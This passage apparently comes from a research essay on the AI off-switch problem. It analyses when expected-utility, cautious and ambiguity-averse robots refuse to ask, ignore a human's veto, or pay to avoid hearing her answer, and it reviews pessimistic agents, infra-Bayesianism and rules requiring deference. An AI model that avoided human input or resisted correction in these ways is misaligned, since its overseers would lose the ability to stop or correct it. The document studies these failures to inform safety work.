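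| How often Alice is wrong | Expected-utility robot, veto | Expected-utility robot, advice | Cautious robot, veto | Cautious robot, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Asks | Asks and obeys | Asks | Asks and obeys |
| 1.2% to 2.0% | Books without asking | Will listen, but books anyway | Asks | Asks and obeys |
| 2.0% to 6.9% | Books without asking | Will listen, but books anyway | Books without asking | Refuses to listen, and books |
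| Above 6.9% | Books without asking | Will listen, but books anyway | Books without asking | Will listen, but books anyway |

The expected-utility robot would reject a veto and start to ignore a "no" at the same error rate, 1.2%. The two limits must be equal because obeying a "no" changes nothing in the states where Alice says yes, and under the sure-thing principle the robot disregards those states. The cautious robot considers those states before Alice answers but disregards them afterwards, so its two limits differ, and it refuses to listen at error rates between them.

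With U from −40 to 60, the cautious robot avoids hearing "yes". If Alice is wrong 30% of the time, the robot would value booking at 3.9 after she approved, and would go ahead. Before it asks, though, it values the plan of booking only with her approval at −1.1, so it does nothing and would give up as much as 1.1 to avoid hearing her answer. The robot avoids her answer in this way when her error rate is between about 26% and 37%. Above that, it wouldn't act on her approval, so hearing it would do no harm.

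These figures, like the limits for the veto, assume that Alice's error rate does not depend on the stakes. The cautious robot's limits would also be higher if Alice were noisily rational, like the human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, because her mistakes would be less serious on average.

### When the robot does not know how reliable she is

A robot may also lack a single estimate of how often people are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan is worth 3 or −1 with equal chance. Alice knows which, and she gives the right answer with probability q. Rob knows only that q is between 0.6 and 1, and uses maximin expected utility.

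Acting at once is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, whatever q is. If Alice says yes, the chance that the plan is good rises to q, so acting is worth 4q − 1. This is lowest when q is 0.6, at 1.4, so Rob acts. If she says no, the chance that the plan is good falls to 1 − q, so acting is worth 3 − 4q. This is lowest when q is 1, at −1, so Rob stops.

Rob can therefore foresee that it will act on "yes" and stop on "no". The table shows what this plan and the other three are worth in advance.

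| Plan | If q is 0.6 | If q is 1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act whatever she says | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act only if she says yes | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Act only if she says no | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 0.7 and not asking is worth 1, so Rob refuses to ask and would sacrifice up to 0.3 to avoid her answer. Before asking, Rob's worst case is that Alice is unreliable and her "no" will block a good plan. Once she has said no, the worst case becomes that she is perfectly reliable and the plan is bad, though no single value of q justifies both.

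A robot that was sure of any one value of q in the range would never lose by asking. If q were 0.75 or less, it would act after either answer and still get 1. If q were higher, it would stop after "no" and get 2q − 0.5, which is more than 1. Rob refuses to ask because it considers a range of values for q, and that range has to include values on both sides of 0.75. If Rob knew that Alice was right at least 75% of the time, following her answer would be worth at least 1, so Rob would have no reason to avoid asking. If Rob knew she was right at most 75% of the time, it would act even after a "no", so her answer could do no harm. Unlike in dilation, any given answer here moves all the probabilities in the range in the same direction, which shows that an ambiguity-averse robot can refuse to ask even when every possible answer is informative.

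A track record could therefore make Rob willing to ask. If Rob learned q exactly before deciding whether to ask, it would be sure of getting at least 1 whatever q was. It would then obey Alice only if her record was good enough.

If Rob can commit to a plan, listening is also harmless here, since Rob could plan to act regardless of her answer, hear it and still get 1. Ye argues more generally that an agent certain to follow the plan that is best in advance should always prefer more informative evidence to less. Campbell-Moore and Salow describe justifying evidence-gathering by appeal to commitment as somewhat trivial.

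Commitment is also of little help in the off-switch game, because the plan that Rob commits to is to ignore Alice, which gives her no more control than she had when Rob refused to ask. A binding veto removes three of the four plans and leaves only "act only if she says yes", which Rob values at 0.7. So in this example Rob rejects a veto whether or not it can commit, but rejects advice only if it can't.

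We can also remove the refusal by changing what Rob believes. In the original set of priors, one number determines how far to trust both a "yes" and a "no". Suppose Rob instead treats these as separate unknowns but still expects each answer half the time. After a "yes", the chance that the plan is good is between 0.6 and 1. After a "no", it is between 0 and 0.4, whatever the chance after a "yes" is. Before Rob asks, the lowest chance that the plan is good is therefore 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0, so acting at once is now worth 0.2 in the worst case. Rob asks, because asking is still worth 0.7.

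Rob's beliefs now have the structure that Lim calls partially identified ambiguity, so Rob would also value a clear answer from Alice at least as highly as a garbled one. But Rob can no longer know that the plan has exactly an even chance of being good.

Messages of unknown reliability can also give the sender more influence, which helps to explain why a maximin agent might not want to hear them. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) discusses a maximin sender who wants a maximin receiver to keep to the status quo, when the receiver would choose something new if left alone. In an earlier analysis that the paper re-examines, the receiver reconsiders after each message, and the sender can use ambiguous messages to make it keep to the status quo every time. If the receiver instead chooses the best whole plan in advance and keeps to it, the sender can achieve this at most three quarters of the time by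 her own worst-case belief, and she could do as well with unambiguous messages. A person who wanted to be able to stop Rob would have more power over it if it reconsidered after every message, but Rob can foresee this and refuse to listen.

### Options that cannot be compared

An agent can also depart from expected utility by leaving some options unranked. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns what a person wants from her past choices. She may have several conflicting utilities, such as comfort and price. In that case, the robot compares its options only by dominance across her utilities, not across states of the world.

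Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain about her utilities. If she makes mistakes, deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain of her utilities, and may or may not be dominated when it is uncertain. The guarantee for a rational human is weaker than in the original game, because the robot may choose any undominated option, and these may include acting without asking. They expect that several utilities would be harder to estimate than one, and that the extra uncertainty would lead the robot to defer more often.

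They also ran 1,000 simulations with a single utility, in which the robot saw 30 noisy preferences before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. They compared four ways of approximating the robot's updated beliefs. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. The three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty produced fairly similar results. This is mildly reassuring given Neth's point that real systems can only approximate conditionalisation, but it does not restore a guarantee.

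Incomplete preferences in the human cause a different problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options she cannot compare, and who may choose at random and reverse her choice the next time. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will treat the reversals as mistakes. In the hotel case, this would raise Rob's estimate of Alice's error rate, and a small rise can be enough to make Rob book without asking. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that the robot's model of the human should allow for options she cannot compare. People who supply preferences to train language models usually have to pick one of two answers, so the data don't show when they could not compare them.

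The same paper also drops continuity, another condition behind expected utility, to make the robot accept shutdown. If the robot's utility is the value of the task plus a separate value for being on or off, it will usually prefer that the shutdown button be pressed or that it be left alone, and will try to bring that about. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make shutting down better if the human asks for it and staying on better if she doesn't, and they rank obedience above everything else. This violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of disobeying outweighs any benefit. Such a robot would obey Alice's "no" however often she was wrong, and she would lose every good hotel she rejected by mistake.

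## What do cautious AI designs and tests of AI systems show?

Some AI researchers have deliberately abandoned expected utility and designed agents that judge each course of action by its worst plausible result, hoping that these agents will avoid harms nobody thought to forbid. The earlier examples suggest that such an agent might refuse input from the person overseeing it, depending on how it decides whether to ask and how it updates on the answer.

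### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from numerical rewards. It starts with a large collection of world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It gives each model a probability and updates by conditionalisation. To choose a policy, it takes the most probable models, one after another, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest. This is maximin expected utility, except that the agent has a probability for every model and uses it only to decide which models to consider.

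In an invented example, the agent has three world models and two ways of doing a task.

| | Model A (60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Lowest value, β = 0.85 | Lowest value, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Familiar method | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An expected-utility maximiser would use the new method, which is worth 0.75 on average. The agent with β = 0.85 would also use it, because models A and B cover 90% of its beliefs, so it ignores C. With β = 0.95, the agent has to include C, so it uses the familiar method.

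An agent like this explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

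Suppose the agent draws a pair in which the mentor would get 0.6. With β = 0.85, the agent expects at least 0.7 from its own plan and keeps control. With β = 0.95, it expects only 0.3, so if the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it has a 15% chance of handing control to the mentor at that step.

A more pessimistic agent therefore asks more, but only because it is pessimistic about itself and not about the mentor. If it also judged the mentor by the worst case, handing over to the mentor would never look better than its own best policy, unless acting at random helped. The mentor in this model sees nothing the agent doesn't, so the agent could follow any policy the mentor might. Rob, who did not know how reliable Alice was, also judged her answers by the worst case, so he refused to ask.

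Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. They prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a pessimistic enough agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it.

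To prove the third result, take any event E, such as a particular kind of accident. One of the agent's models is a doomsday model, which matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against this model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday model in its set. Every policy that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or hands over. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that it is bad. Writing w for the doomsday model's prior probability:

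probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w

If w is one in a thousand, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which would raise the probability assigned to the true model and so reduce the pessimism required.

If nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch, doing so is an unprecedented event. The theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do it, provided the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. But this agent has already acted without asking, and it does so more and more often. The guarantee might therefore keep the agent from disabling the switch without making it wait for anyone to use it.

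Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example in which designers want the agent to avoid information. An agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on the number they type into a keyboard. A Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would expect little reward from doing so, because one of its plausible models predicts that this would displease the operators. This information is not free, because getting it requires a harmful act. An agent that experiments only when its worst-case model predicts that it is safe to do so may still accept all free information.

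The design is not practical. Working out the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the results about performance and asking describe only the long run.

### Carrying forward what the agent has ruled out

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced another worst-case theory in their 2020 sequence of posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*. It addresses agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world, such as any agent too small to model a world that contains the agent. The agent uses hypotheses that leave some probabilities open and judges each policy by its lowest value. In an introduction to the theory, adamShimi explains that it also keeps updates from discarding useful information.

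The update matters most for refusing information. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set it out in a simple form. Each member of the agent's set is a probability function with two extra numbers, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a policy at:

λ × expected utility + b

When the agent learns something, it drops the possibilities it has ruled out, as in conditionalisation. But it also adds to b the value its policy would have earned in those possibilities, weighted by how likely they were.

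We can apply this to the bet on the two urns with an unknown mix, which wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. The best plan in advance was to bet after either answer, which is worth 1 under every prior. Suppose the agent adopts this plan and hears "X". The table compares the usual prior-by-prior update with the infra-Bayesian one, before a rescaling that does not change the ranking. It shows only the two extreme priors, because no prior in between can have the lowest value.

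| After hearing "X" | All black marbles in X | All black marbles in Y | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, usual update | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Decline, usual update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet, infra-Bayesian update | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1 | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Decline, infra-Bayesian update | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the last two rows, the second term is what the agent would have earned by betting if the answer had been "Y". The mistakes about the two urns still offset each other, so the agent bets as it planned. It therefore had no reason to pay to avoid the answer. It also keeps its original belief that the chance of black is ½, unlike an agent that enlarges its set of priors until the set is rectangular.

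The update gives the agent the benefits of commitment without a device to bind it, but its later choices then depend on what would have happened if it had learned something else. If it had planned to decline after "Y", betting after "X" would have had a worst case of −0.5, so it would have declined after "X" too. Like Machina's agent, this one gives up separability, and anyone who finds it odd to care about the urn that the coin did not select will object to both.

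The update has the same drawback for human oversight as commitment. If Rob used it without knowing how reliable Alice was, Rob would listen to her but act even if she said no, and would still reject a binding veto.

Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which a decision does not affect the next situation the agent faces. If the set has only one member, the update reduces to conditionalisation, so the agent becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. In a setting with unknown probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best policy) than standard agents, and in Newcomb's problem it chose the best strategy. Neither experiment tested whether the agent would let a person stop it.

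### Asking for help and paying for questions

In Plaut and colleagues' *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent is cautious because its goal is to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. At each step it acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. If the payoff is 0.999 at every step, the average is also 0.999, but the product over a thousand steps is only about 37%.

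Maximising the probability of avoiding catastrophe is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which avoiding catastrophe has utility 1 and any other outcome has utility 0. An agent can therefore be extremely cautious without violating the independence axiom or refusing free information because of such a violation.

Plaut and colleagues want the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help at a rate that falls to zero. They show that this is generally impossible because an agent that does not keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It becomes possible if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations and if the mentor's policy is one that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. As in Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent eventually stops consulting the mentor. Someone holding an off switch, by contrast,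 may want the agent to keep listening, especially once it seems to need no help.

In both models the designers limit how often the agent asks. In the signalling model by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot learns a person's tastes from her past choices. If asking her carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers, even if she is always right. An uncertain robot defers only if her possible corrections are worth more than the penalty. In the hotel case where U runs from −10 to 90, for instance, Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so any penalty above 0.5 would make Rob book without permission. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot.

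They also consider a person who cannot distinguish between two options of nearly equal value. Suppose a new risotto recipe is worth 5 to her and her usual one 4.8, but she notices only differences above 0.5. If the robot asks, she accepts both, so asking has two possible values in the model, 5 and 4.8, each minus a small penalty for her imprecision. With a penalty of 0.1, these are 4.9 and 4.7. A robot that knows the recipes' true values will use the new one without asking, since 5 is higher than both.

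When the robot is uncertain about the human's tastes, asking may have two expected values, and the robot's choice depends on how it compares a pair of values with a single one. Under a strict rule, it asks only if the lower value is at least as good as its best alternative, while a lenient rule requires this only of the higher value. Incomparability can thus make the robot more or less willing to defer without changing its beliefs.

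Benavoli and colleagues address Neth's worry that people may mislead the robot. They prove that an honest message is always best for the person, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. But they add that someone who makes random errors may do better in a single round by sending a misleading message. The result also depends on the robot having her utility as its goal.

### Language models and unknown probabilities

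Today's language models have no programmed decision rule, so researchers have to infer one from the models' choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an urn with an unknown chance, at various stakes. Most models chose the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

The models include Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. Several are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current systems may behave differently. The preference also changed when the researchers used one of their methods to steer the models towards sadness, with Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B moving closer to neutrality.

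A strong preference for the known gamble does not show that a model violates the sure-thing principle. If both options carry the same prize and the model assigns equal probabilities to winning and losing with the unknown urn, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent and may pick the known gamble every time. Ellsberg's argument requires two choices that no single probability can explain, or evidence that the agent will give something up to avoid the unknown urn. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question based on Ellsberg's in a larger set of tests, and each model has to state its choice, confidence and reasons. Stated reasons may help to interpret a choice, but cannot replace the second choice in Ellsberg's argument.

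Evidence about independence requires a similar pair. In Allais's case, a model would have to choose between L1 and L2 and also between L3 and L4. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) discusses Allais's paradox but tests models on the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. A low bid from a language model would not show that it violates independence, because an expected-utility maximiser can also bid low if extra money is worth less and less to it. The design is more useful where it varies the structure of the decision to see whether a model's valuation stays coherent.

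*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) develops a method for measuring how closely choices follow expected utility and applies it to a language model. Measuring the degree suits these systems better than classifying them as rational or irrational. But even a small departure from expected utility could matter in an off-switch problem, where an error rate of 1 or 2% can change Rob's decision.

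Language models also learn from text that describes human choices, including those in the classic experiments, so a model may give Allais's or Ellsberg's answers because they appeared in its training text. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests this with lotteries based on a coin toss. Before the models chose, the researchers told some that most people had rejected the less attractive lotteries, with 75% turning down lottery E, and told others that 65% had accepted it. They also varied the size of the reported experiment, from 43 people to 10,583. If a model's choices follow the report, its apparent dislike of losses may be copied from other people and may vanish when the prompt describes different people. It would then be a mistake to use a fixed risk function r to predict which information the model will refuse.

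None of these choices shows that a model would refuse free information, because picking the known gamble, rejecting a lottery or bidding a low price does not involve turning down information. An AI agent's going ahead without asking its user is not enough evidence either, because asking may take time, the agent may be too sure of what the user wants, or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks without interruption. A test with the Allais tickets could separate these explanations. It would offer the agent L1 and L2, make the information free, and let the agent pay to block a message that it would otherwise receive.

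| Why the agent did not ask before | Message giving the range (tickets 1–11 or not) | Message giving the exact number |
|---|---|---|
| Asking had a cost | Indifferent, if it maximises expected utility | Wants it |
| It is certain that it knows its ticket | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| It has a habit of not asking questions | No reason to pay to block it | No reason to pay to block it |
| It is risk-weighted, with r(x) = x² | Pays up to 9.9 to block it | Pays up to 10 to receive it |

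Only the risk-weighted agent pays both to avoid the vaguer message and to receive the precise one. The experiment would need unfamiliar wording and payoffs, since a model may recognise Allais's lotteries, and a check that the model understands each message. A model whose preferences violate independence could still accept the vaguer message, as the naive agent does, if it fails to plan ahead.

### Requiring deference by rule

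In the off-switch game, the AI defers because it expects deferring to lead to better results. A developer can instead train an AI to defer regardless of what it expects. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft in September 2026, sets rules of this kind for Microsoft's own models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code's Human Control Requirements say that models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, stay within their authorised scope, use no more access than a task needs, and stop autonomous work when their authorisation expires. Businesses that deploy the models and their users can adjust much of the models' behaviour but cannot override these requirements.

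Under Microsoft's draft AI rulebook, a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. For ordinary requests, models should instead weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the downside of refusing unnecessarily, which is closer to an expected-utility calculation. Human control is not part of that calculation, much as in the proposals to rank obedience above everything else.

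A rule that makes an AI ask and obey does not depend on the model's attitude to risk, its priors or its estimate of human error. In the hotel case with U from −10 to 90, making Rob ask and obey lowers the average payoff by only 0.32 if Alice is wrong 2% of the time. That is a small loss for a working veto, though it grows with her error rate.

But a duty to accept shutdown does not include a duty to ask first. Rob could avoid Alice's input by booking the hotel before she knows about it, and still obey every shutdown command. The requirements on scope and access partly close this gap, because they can make the booking unauthorised until Alice agrees. How much they help depends on how precisely someone has defined the scope, but the off-switch game was meant for cases in which people cannot specify everything they want.

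The developer must also get the model to follow the rule. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft. It asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the first evaluations will cover 15 kinds of behaviour. One scenario tests whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without also undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its models, so passing them would be limited evidence about an agent with real access to files. They also start after a person has given an instruction, so Microsoft would need another scenario to test whether the model avoids giving people the chance to instruct it.
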